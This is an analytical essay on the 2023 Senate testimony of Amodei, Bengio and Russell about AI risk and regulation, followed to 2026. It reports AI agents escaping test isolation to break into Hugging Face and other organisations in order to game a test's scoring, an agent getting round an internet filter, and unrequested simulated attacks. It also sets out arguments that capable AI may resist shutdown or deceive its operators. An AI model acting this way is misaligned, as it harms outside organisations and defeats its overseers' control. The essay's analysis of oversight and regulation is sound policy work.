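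Bengio had changed his mind because AI had gained abilities that he and many other experts had not expected. The methods behind ChatGPT were not revolutionary, but they had produced these abilities when combined with huge amounts of data and computing power. It had become hard to tell in a text conversation whether one was talking to a person or a machine, which Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 as a milestone for AI. Bengio also pointed out that progress had outrun expectations many times in the previous decade. That is a reason for forecasters to shorten their estimates, but it doesn't show by how much.

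Bengio did not expect AI to stop at the human level. Digital systems can learn from many sources at once across connected computers, and people can copy and run them almost indefinitely. He estimated that a person reading every day would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to get through the text that ChatGPT absorbed in a few months.

Bengio said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award with him, shared his estimate. Russell reported that Hinton expected AGI in 5 to 20 years. Hinton thought that researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, but Bengio and LeCun thought that AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning. Bengio added that, based on his own research, he believed a breakthrough on those aspects could be close.

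He was probably right about that. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and other developers soon produced similar models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Using the method set out in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the hearing. By spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR regards its measurements beyond 16 hours as unreliable.

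This does not mean that AI will match people at most mental work by any particular date, and forecasters still disagreed widely in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032. LeCun, whose agreement Bengio had cited, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

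The five years that worried Bengio most end in July 2028, and his full range runs into the 2040s, so nobody can yet judge the estimate. It would also have been hard to prove wrong. The short end of the range was the most useful part for senators, because a law that took five years to pass and enforce would come too late if he was right about those five years.

Bengio's August statement is easier to assess because it gave only one to three years for misuse of AI to directly threaten democracy and national security. AI systems gained the abilities for such misuse in that time. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. OpenAI's rating of Astra came a few weeks after the three years ended. But experiments on persuasion do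 not measure damage to an election, and Bengio did not specify how severe a threat had to be to count.

His argument that highly capable AI would be dangerous began with the difference between a system's goals and its skill at achieving them. Greater skill does not bring better goals, so if someone replaces a useful instruction with a malicious one, a capable system may carry it out just as well. Bengio noted that Auto-GPT, a program that made GPT-4 act on the internet without waiting for a person, had already shown how easily people could turn a chatbot into a system that takes actions. Amodei told the senators that such systems were "not particularly effective" yet.

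Even a well-meaning user has trouble specifying a goal. Bengio compared this to writing a contract. A company cannot list every circumstance in advance, so a supplier can follow the letter of the agreement while ignoring its spirit. A goal given to an AI system has similar loopholes. Developers tend to close them only after a system has exploited them, and Bengio thought they might get only a few chances to do so with superhuman AI.

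Loss of control could then follow. A system pursuing almost any goal will fail if somebody switches it off, so staying on becomes part of its plan, even though nobody asked for that. It may then act to stop people from switching it off. Bengio conceded that this might sound like science fiction, but he called it "sound and real computer science".

Bengio also answered the objection that a program on a computer cannot do much physical harm. He asked the reader to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and asked whether it would be impossible for it to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or pay people to do things for it. He argued that safety requires a strong guarantee that such things cannot happen. But the scenario assumes most of the danger by giving the AI superhuman skill at hacking and manipulation. In 2023 Bengio could not point to any system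 with those abilities, so how soon the danger might arrive depended on his forecast of when AI would gain them.

He grouped the conditions for major harm under four factors:

- access: who can use or alter powerful AI, and under what rules and oversight
- alignment: whether the system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values
- raw intellectual power: how capable the system is, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data
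- scope of action: how much the system can affect, either directly, for example through the internet, or by influencing people

The factors are not a prediction, so later events cannot prove them wrong. But they gave senators several places to intervene, and Bengio organised his requests to Congress around them. A government that could not solve alignment could still limit who had access to a system or what the system was connected to. Bengio told Blumenthal that the right regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely. He said this came from his calculations, but he did not explain them or give the starting probability.

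### Russell's argument about control

Russell based his case on AI researchers' early definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. For most of the field's history, people have built such machines and then given them an objective, such as checkmate or the shortest route home. Russell called this approach the "standard model" of AI.

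Russell argued that people are bad at stating what they want. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A machine with a badly stated objective will pursue it anyway. A more intelligent machine can also acquire more resources, deceive people about its intentions and take steps to stop them from interfering, because these help it achieve its objective. His argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. He compared people's position to that of a chess player losing to a better program.

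His real-world example was social media. He told the senators that recommendation algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had "learned to do so by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". In writing, he more carefully attributed the claim about manipulation to theoretical analysis and simulations, and said that researchers could not run large experiments to test it because the platforms kept their data secret. The example illustrates the argument well, but he presented it to the senators as a finding when it was a hypothesis in 2023.

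Language models raised a further problem because developers train them to imitate human writing instead of giving them an objective of the usual kind. People usually write for a purpose, such as persuading a reader or getting elected, and Russell thought it reasonable to expect a model to pick up such purposes too. He compared these purposes to languages. A model can learn several languages separately, and the conversation determines which one it uses.

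Russell gave the example of Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine. In a conversation with the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, it kept declaring its love for him and telling him to leave his wife, however often he changed the subject. Russell interpreted this as the model pursuing a goal that something in the conversation had activated. A simpler possibility is that the model was continuing a romantic story like the many in its training data. Russell's point was that nobody could look inside the model to find out. He wrote that language models "may" absorb human goals, but when speaking he said they "probably" do.

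The two halves of his argument are less consistent than his testimony suggests. The King Midas problem concerns a machine that pursues one fixed objective by every available means. The language models he described have many inconsistent goals, so the same model may argue for climate action with one user and against it with another. Such a model is hard to predict, but it is less obvious why it would gather resources or resist correction over a long period.

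Russell had better evidence for the claim that developers did not understand their systems. Researchers in his group had studied Go programs that rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. The programs' makers had evidently not known about the weakness, which implies that long success in tests does not guarantee that a system will behave well in a new situation.

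He wrote that language models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, could not deliberate for long before answering and still could not do multi-digit addition correctly. Models that reason at length have since overcome much of this. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

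Russell had allowed for something like this. He named Auto-GPT and a Google project as attempts to get around the weaknesses. To warn against complacency, he recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Russell also thought that more data and computing power would probably not be enough to reach AGI, and that researchers still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. No one can settle that yet, because developers have changed their training methods as well as enlarging their models, and either could explain further progress.

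### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In 2023, little direct evidence supported the argument about control. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, began to break into computer systems their developers had not meant them to access.

The largest incident took place in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

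Anthropic disclosed similar problems on 30 July 2026, when it said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had configured wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

These incidents fit what Bengio and Russell had said about badly specified goals. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill within a test, but the agents targeted the scoring system instead and went outside the test's limits to do so. Two of Bengio's four factors, alignment and scope of action, failed together, since proper isolation would have contained agents with the wrong goals. The incidents are weaker evidence for Russell's idea that language models absorb human ambitions, because a goal the developers had set themselves, a good score, is enough to explain what METR found.

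The developers had asked these agents to attack computers, and the agents went too far with that task. This is a more limited failure than an attack by a system asked to write a report. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs in a controlled test by Britain's AI Security Institute. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. Russell's argument would predict such a rise in a more capable system, though the comparison covers two models and the testers had switched off some of Astra's safeguards.

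People could still stop these systems once they knew what was happening, so none of this was loss of control in the full sense that the witnesses had warned about. When another OpenAI agent got round an internet filter on 20 September 2026, the company stopped the affected training run. But OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier, on 13 July.

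## What the three witnesses asked Congress to do

Amodei, Bengio and Russell all told the senators that voluntary promises were not enough. Four days before the July hearing, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models, but no law held them to it. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* pointed out that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems and then committed only to "give significant attention" to them. All three wanted Congress to require independent testing and supported some way of taking dangerous systems off the market.

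Amodei concentrated on what a developer should do before releasing a model, while Russell focused more on the consequences for a company whose system misbehaved. Bengio's requests covered nearly every stage, from development to the harm a system might cause.

| Witness | Request | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A secure supply chain for chips and trained models | Before and during training, and while a company stores the model |
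| Amodei | Mandatory safety tests, with outside and government testers | During training and before release |
| Amodei | Money for federal measurement work and for research on testing | Ahead of the tests |
| Bengio | Licences and independent audits | From development onwards |
| Bengio | Legal liability | After harm |
| Bengio | Safety research funded on the scale of capability research | Continuously |
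| Bengio | Multilateral laboratories working on countermeasures | Before a rogue AI appears |
| Bengio | Limits on releasing large pretrained models | At release |
| Russell | A national regulatory agency | At every stage |
| Russell | A right to know whether one is dealing with a machine | During use |
| Russell | No algorithm that can decide to kill | At the design stage |
| Russell | A kill switch triggered by intrusion or self-replication | During use |
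| Russell | Forced recall | After a violation |
| Russell | Computers that run only code proved safe | Each time a program starts |

### Tests before release

Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. In his written testimony, he asked for a law requiring developers to test new and powerful models at regular points during training and again before release. Testing during training would let a developer deal with a dangerous ability before the model became more capable. He gave priority to national security risks, such as misuse of biology, and wanted government experts and independent organisations to do some of the testing.

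The same system could later include tests for bias, privacy, child safety and copyright. It could also test whether a model was able to escape human control. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was already trying to write such tests.

Under the White House commitments, a company had to test its models but could release one even if it found a danger. Amodei wanted to require models to pass the tests before release. He wrote that strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", which might be necessary because developers had trouble controlling their systems even when they made safety a priority. He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first to pass. The proposal was a large concession from a chief executive whose own products would face the tests, but he did not say what score would count as a pass.

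Amodei thought the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". The tests were meant to make releasing a model safe, but a developer could not easily discover everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it to the public. He therefore asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. He also backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public facility that would give researchers outside the big companies the computing power to study AI. He warned Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the risks, regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

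Amodei suggested NIST oversee the testing. But NIST is not a regulator, so Congress would have had to give it new powers or find another body to stop a company from releasing a model that failed the tests.

### The chip and model supply chain

Amodei first asked Congress to keep the technology out of hostile hands. He described a supply chain that runs from chipmaking machines to the chips developers use for training to the finished models on a company's servers. Only a few suppliers make the machines and the most advanced chips, so a government can control who buys them. A trained model is harder to protect because a thief only has to copy it. Amodei proposed requiring companies that build frontier models to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

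He presented this as a condition for the testing regime. Strict rules would slow American companies down, and he thought the country could accept the delay if its adversaries could neither buy the best chips nor steal the best models. He said control of the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room".

Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions the month before, told the subcommittee that people had slightly overstated the threat from China and that its developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. If he was right, the United States already had enough of a lead over China to regulate its own companies.

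### Licences, audits and liability

Amodei's tests applied to models, but Bengio also wanted to control who could work on them. In his written testimony, he compared access to powerful AI with permission to fly a passenger jet or read state secrets, which governments give to a small number of people they have checked for skill and trustworthiness. He thought restricting access this way made accidents much less likely.

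All licence holders would have to assess and reduce the harm their systems could do, and document their safety work before training, before release and afterwards. Independent auditors would check that work. Developers would also have to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, so that the government would know where the most powerful systems were. Bengio wanted criminal penalties for developing or deploying AI with dangerous capabilities, and closer scrutiny than governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power.

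In a less prominent part of his testimony, Bengio suggested strict requirements or a ban on highly advanced reinforcement learning systems until developers had clear evidence that they were safe. These systems learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and Bengio thought the method could give an AI goals of its own. No senator asked about the proposal. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train the models that reason at length, beginning with OpenAI's o1, so a ban would have blocked one of the main sources of progress after 2023. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

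Russell also supported licences, and wanted companies to register their hardware and software and possibly their large training runs. He argued that in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, the provider has to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. He accepted that an AI company unable to show this would not be able to sell its product.

Bengio also told the senators that companies should face liability, though he did not explain in detail how it would work. Liability lets injured people sue, which gives a company a financial reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. It is much weaker against catastrophic risk, because a company cannot pay for damage that costs more than it owns, so its managers have too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Licences and tests are meant to keep a system that could cause such damage from being used at all.

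### Russell's case for recall

Russell proposed that companies should have to withdraw a system immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons, defamed real people or did anything else on a short list. Companies might also have to pay a fine.

Russell defended this to Blumenthal as a way of directing private money towards safety. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups working on AGI. He compared this with the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in most of the sciences and had a little under $10 billion a year. He concluded that no government agency could match the companies' resources.

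Stuart Russell proposed recalls as an alternative to outspending private investors. A company that had to withdraw its system would lose the income from it until it could show that the system would never repeat the violation, which would require understanding how the system worked. Investors would therefore have reason to fund that research in advance, and a company that still could not explain its system would have reason to design a different one.

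Russell's figures were rough. He told the senators that investment was about 10 times the foundation's whole budget, which is true only if both amounts cover the same length of time. His written testimony specified the period and gave a lower figure of $20 billion in the first three months of 2023, or just under $7 billion a month. He took that figure from a newspaper article by the investor Ian Hogarth. His argument also works with the lower figure, because it requires only that private spending far exceed anything the government could offer.

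Whether Russell's recall rule would have the effect he wanted depends on which violations trigger it. He testified that ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had been convicted of bribery. Under his rule, OpenAI would have had to withdraw ChatGPT until it could show that nothing similar would ever happen again, which no developer of a large language model could have shown in 2023.

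Russell expected companies to reply that language models have no notion of truth, and he told the senators that this was "no excuse". His proposal was therefore much stricter than "recall" suggests. Applied as written, it could have removed every major chatbot from the market until researchers understood them far better. A regulator unwilling to do that would have had to make exceptions, and companies that expected exceptions would have had less reason to change. Congress could have avoided this problem by limiting recalls to self-replication, intrusion and weapons, and leaving defamation to the courts.

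A recall also comes after the system has done something wrong, which is too late if the system has helped somebody start a pandemic. Amodei preferred to catch dangers in tests, but he expected the tests to miss some and agreed that the government needed a way to recall or modify a system afterwards. Russell added that recall would work only if companies reported what had gone wrong. No law required such reports, and all three witnesses said they would support one that did.

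### The kill switch and safe computers

Russell took the kill switch from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, drew up in 2018. A provider would have to build in a way to stop its system and show that it worked. The mechanism would also have to stop any copies of the system and any active programs it had created. The provider would have to use the mechanism if it detected certain events, such as self-replication.

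The switch may no longer work once those events have happened. A provider can turn off its own servers, but it does not control a copy on somebody else's computer. Bengio had warned the same senators that a capable AI might act to stop people from switching it off. Russell's requirement covers copies, but he did not explain how a provider could show in advance that it could find them all.

Even a perfect switch is useless until the operator knows to press it. Intrusion was one of Russell's triggers for the switch, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. The requirement would still have some value, because it would oblige companies to watch for intrusion and decide beforehand how to respond.

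Russell's most ambitious idea dealt with people who ignore the law. An ordinary computer runs almost any program unless security software recognises it as malicious. Russell wanted computers that would refuse to run a program unless they could confirm that it was safe. He envisaged two stages:

- At first, the computer would check for a digital signature from an authorised software producer, as many web browsers already do.
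- Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it had certain safety properties, and the computer would check the proof before running it.

The second stage relies on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a computer can check a finished one quickly, so the software's producer does most of the work. The user doesn't have to trust the producer or any licensing authority, because a false proof fails the check.

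A criminal could try to evade the system by making computers without the check. Russell thought this would be too expensive, because only a few manufacturers make the most advanced chips and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. He admitted the transition would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Software companies could speed up the transition by releasing new versions that ran only on the safer machines.

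Proving that a system is safe requires a definition of safety that a computer can check. A programmer can prove that a program never reads memory it has no right to read, but nobody knew how to express "will not help build a weapon" or "will not resist its operators" in such a form. A language model's behaviour also depends on billions of numbers whose meaning its developers do not understand. Russell acknowledged elsewhere in his testimony that researchers could not write a criterion that would rule out only the systems that threatened humanity's existence. His first stage avoided this problem, but somebody would have to decide who could sign software, and that would in effect be a licence.

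### The right to know and the ban on killing

Russell asked for people to have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. A company can easily make its own chatbot identify itself, but people who use AI to deceive others will not label the result, and Russell doubted that anyone could reliably recognise a short piece of machine-written text. He described a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, under which developers would store every output of their models in encrypted form. A social media platform could then check a suspicious post against the store without seeing anybody's private conversations. This check would not catch text from a model that somebody ran privately.

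He also wanted to ban algorithms that can decide to kill people, especially where nuclear weapons were involved. The United States and China had both said that AI should not take part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons, so he saw an opportunity for an agreement. He recognised that a general ban on autonomous weapons would be politically difficult and that military matters belonged to other committees. For civilian life, he suggested barring computers from controlling devices designed to cause physical harm, such as a door camera fitted with a weapon to deter intruders.

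### Safety research and countermeasures

Bengio expected some people to ignore regulation, so he asked for research on countermeasures to protect people from a rogue AI or from criminals using AI. This research would itself need powerful AI, and he warned that researchers would have to be careful not to create the problem they were trying to solve.

He had several reasons for wanting a network of laboratories in different countries instead of one national centre:

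- Nobody knew which approach would succeed, so it made sense to try more than one.
- A government that was democratic at the start might not remain so, and no single country should then be the only one in control of a superhuman AI.
- Multilateral oversight would make an arms race between governments less likely.

Bengio thought independent non-profit organisations should run the laboratories, so that neither profit nor national advantage would distract them. He suggested starting with the G7 or Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The laboratories would share some of their results only with trusted partners. He wanted China and everyone else to join a separate agreement on basic safety rules, and called for a treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

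Bengio's plan would require governments to share some of their most sensitive security research with organisations they did not run. He also wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell had just told the senators that no government agency could match the companies' spending, so most of the money would have to come from the companies. Bengio seems to have accepted this, because he later asked for incentives for companies as well as direct funding for non-profits. Russell's recall rule was one such incentive.

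Amodei asked for much less international cooperation. In his written testimony, he discussed foreign countries mainly as places the United States should protect its technology from, and he did not propose a treaty.

### A new agency or existing ones

Russell and Bengio wanted Congress to create a single agency for AI. Russell's strongest argument was that an agency with the power to write rules could respond quickly to unforeseen changes, without waiting for Congress. The European Union had spent years on its AI Act and then had to add a section for large language models, which the drafters had not foreseen. An agency would also bring technical experts into the government. Bengio added that the country needed a single voice in negotiations abroad, which it would not have if 10 agencies each regulated part of the subject.

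Amodei told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created an agency or gave more authority to existing ones, so long as it acted quickly. Speed mattered to him because he expected serious biological risks by 2025 or 2026, and a new agency might have spent much of the time before then hiring staff. Russell and Bengio worried about dangers that might continue for decades, which gave them more reason to build an institution. Congress could have started with NIST and created an agency later, but none of the witnesses proposed this.

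### Whether to restrict open-weight models

The witnesses agreed that publishing the most capable models could become dangerous, but they disagreed about how soon. Bengio wanted developers to immediately stop releasing large pretrained models. He said that training such a model cost around $100 million, whereas adapting a published one to a new purpose, such as posing as an internet troll, cost very little. Publication therefore gives people the part they could not afford to make themselves. He thought a government could still act because only a few companies could train models of that size.

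Amodei was milder about the models already published, saying that their risks were "relatively limited" and that he was not sure he objected to them. He thought small and medium-sized open models might do more good than harm. But he worried that in two to three years somebody might publish a model that could help with biological weapons. RAND's 2024 experiment found that the models of summer 2023 gave would-be attackers no significant benefit, which supports his view of the risk at that time.

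He mainly argued that a company cannot take back a model once it has published it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or change the model, but it loses these powers once others have the model. Russell's recall and kill switch would not work on an open-weight model, because the developer could withdraw only its own copy.

Russell proposed liability instead of a ban. He imagined a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label telling customers not to put too much in one place. He said the label would not free the company from blame if somebody made a bomb. The comparison holds only if a published model is about as dangerous as uranium, which is disputed. Unlike uranium, which ordinary shoppers have no use for, a language model has many uses for students, small companies and scientists.

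Defenders of open models argue that publication lets outsiders find faults, allows small companies to compete and prevents a few large ones from controlling the technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the best known of these defenders. Hendrix lists him as a witness at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2023. Bengio had supported open source throughout his career and conceded most of these benefits. He said that only a tiny minority of published code was dangerous, and he wanted the government to define what counted as dangerous and keep the definition up to date.

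A threshold of this kind answers much of the objection, since it would leave ordinary open-source work alone, but it does less about foreign developers. Bengio's belief that the government could act depended on the few capable companies being within its reach, which was no longer true by September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed the highest score for an open-weight model. The two models Xiaomi named as its closest rivals were also Chinese, and an American ban would not stop anyone from downloading these models.

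### The case against licensing

Marcus had told the subcommittee in May that burdensome rules would favour the largest companies, and Blumenthal returned to regulatory capture in July. He said agencies often became "captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate". All three witnesses nodded at his proposal to let individuals sue AI companies directly, so that an agency under the companies' influence would not be the only check on them.

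Bengio proposed a different remedy for the concentration of power. A substantial share of licensed organisations would have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, either because they received public money or because they worked for the global public good. This would prevent a handful of companies from holding all the licences, but not from influencing the regulator.

Russell replied that licences need not be a heavy burden. He wrote that an American restaurant needs about 10 kinds of permit, yet around 50,000 new restaurants still open every year. He joked that sandwiches had far more regulations than AI. The restaurant comparison shows that permits can coexist with plenty of new businesses, but an inspector knows how to tell whether a kitchen is safe, and nobody had an equivalent test for a frontier model.

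The lack of reliable tests is the more serious objection. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. Amodei conceded that a company could design a test with the best intentions and later find it misleading. If a regulator relied on such a test, the regulator's approval might give people unwarranted confidence.

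Amodei said the government would be "shooting in the dark" without tests, and that it should write the rules so that better tests could replace bad ones automatically. Aviation regulators had also begun with little idea of why aircraft crashed. Russell drew a harsher conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. He argued that a company should not sell a system it can't show is safe, and that developing better tests is the company's responsibility.

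These answers lead to different laws. Amodei's would allow a model that passed the best tests of its time, even though those tests might have missed something, while Russell's would hold back many harmless models. The choice depends largely on how bad the worst mistake could be. Amodei's approach seems sufficient for misinformation, where a regulator can correct an error later. The case for Russell's is stronger when the risk is loss of control, but he admitted that nobody could identify which systems carried that risk, so a regulator following him would have had to restrict a very broad class of AI.

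Tests improved after 2023, but the break-ins of 2026 began during tests. The tests that Amodei wanted therefore need safety rules too.

### How their positions changed

Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency in May 2023, moved furthest from his original request. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" if developers had to get the government's approval before releasing a model, as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. When senators asked him about a more modest plan for NIST to set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to Tech Policy Press. He said he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

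In 2023, Altman wanted licensing to be ready for when AI approached AGI, so one would have expected him to favor it more as AI advanced. Two years later his company's models were much more capable, and *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) still gave the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. If licensing had become less attractive to him, it was not because AGI was further away.

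The politics had changed more than the argument. Republicans now controlled the Senate and the White House, and the hearing was about winning a race against China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. In a comment quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford compared Altman's two positions and noted that the discussion had moved from restricting AI to expanding it. Altman may have changed his mind or told each group of senators roughly what it wanted to hear.

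OpenAI then partly returned to its earlier position. On 9 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

Amodei never rejected regulation in this way, but for a time he asked for less of it. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Bengio and Russell supported it more firmly, but the governor vetoed it.

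In June 2025 Amodei wrote a New York Times essay, *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, opposing a plan in Congress to ban state AI laws for 10 years. He proposed a national transparency standard instead, which would require developers of frontier models to publish how they tested for serious risks and what they did about them. This was weaker than his 2023 request, because a company could comply by describing its tests honestly, whether or not its model would have passed an official one. It would also have been easier to enact, and the government would not have had to choose a test while the science was still at an early stage.

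Amodei had told the Senate that a slowdown might be necessary, and his company, Anthropic, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise for cases in which it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development…*, September 2026). Evaluators inside the companies could do much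 of the testing during training that Amodei had described in 2023, though a company's promise to admit them does not have the force of law. Amodei's emphasis on global cooperation was new, as his 2023 testimony had left that subject to Bengio and Russell.

Those two changed less. Bengio revised his testimony for publication as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, which again argues for regulation and public investment in research. He sent the Senate further requests in December 2023. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that does, privately and on a smaller scale, the kind of research he had asked governments to fund. It is trying to build AI without goals of its own.

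In October 2025, Bengio and Russell signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This went further than the six-month pause they had requested in March 2023, because it had no end date. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. He had made a similar argument to the Senate, that companies should prove their systems safe before selling them, but the statement applied this rule before development began.

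## How senators questioned the July witnesses

Five of the subcommittee's 11 members attended the July hearing. Blumenthal, Hawley, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn spoke. Ossoff, who had pressed Altman in May on where to set a licensing threshold, also attended, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript records nothing from him. Many senators were still flying back to Washington that day, and Blumenthal had landed less than an hour earlier.

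Klobuchar and Blackburn each took one seven-minute round. Only Blumenthal and Hawley questioned the witnesses for the rest of the two-and-a-quarter-hour hearing, so it mostly followed their interests.

### The subjects of the questions

The table counts each matter a senator asked about as one question, including any follow-ups, whether the senator asked one witness or all three. It groups questions by the subject the senator raised, regardless of the answer. It leaves out rhetorical questions and the invitation to make closing remarks.

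| Subject | Blumenthal | Hawley | Klobuchar | Blackburn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and deepfakes | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 |
| China, Taiwan and foreign competition | 1 | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| Catastrophic risk | 3 | – | – | – | 3 |
| Privacy and artists | – | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Corporate control | – | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Labour | – | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Rules for AI in general | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
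| Total | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 |

Only Blumenthal asked about catastrophic risk. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures against superhuman AI, whether the law should require a way to shut systems down, and how well qualified the people who test for biological dangers should be. The total rises from three questions to five if it includes his questions about open-weight models and accident reporting, which drew answers that touched on catastrophe. The question about countermeasures drew some of the longest answers of the afternoon, so the subject took up somewhat more of the hearing than these counts suggest.

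### Elections, scams and musicians

Klobuchar acknowledged in her opening remarks that elections, her main interest, were "not as much our focus today". She chaired the Senate Rules Committee and was working on a bill to label campaign material made with AI. She doubted that a label would be enough, since a voter could watch an entire fake speech by Joe Biden or Donald Trump before seeing a small mark at the end. Russell suggested a big red frame around machine-made images, comparing it to the rules that require credit card companies to print their interest rates in large type. Klobuchar replied that a credit card was hardly comparable to a false report of a nuclear explosion.

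She then asked Amodei how to stop fraudsters from cloning a granddaughter's voice to get money out of a grandmother. He said this was already illegal and that he would favour stronger protections. Bengio wanted the penalties for "counterfeiting humans" to be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money. When Klobuchar asked why researchers needed access to social media companies' data, Russell said he had spent three years negotiating access with a large platform, which pulled out at the end.

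Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. She spent most of her time on privacy and Nashville's musicians. She said the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Blackburn also asked how songwriters would earn a living once AI could imitate them. Russell said he was not an expert on copyright and recommended a colleague, Pam Samuelson, for a future hearing.

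### Hawley and Google's stake in Anthropic

Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and he spent his first round asking Amodei who controlled Anthropic. Amodei confirmed that Google was an investor and guessed that its stake was in the "low double digits", but he did not remember the exact figure. Hawley cited press reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least 10 per cent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. Amodei said Google had no board seats and the relationship was mainly about hardware, because Anthropic needed chips to train its models. The investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

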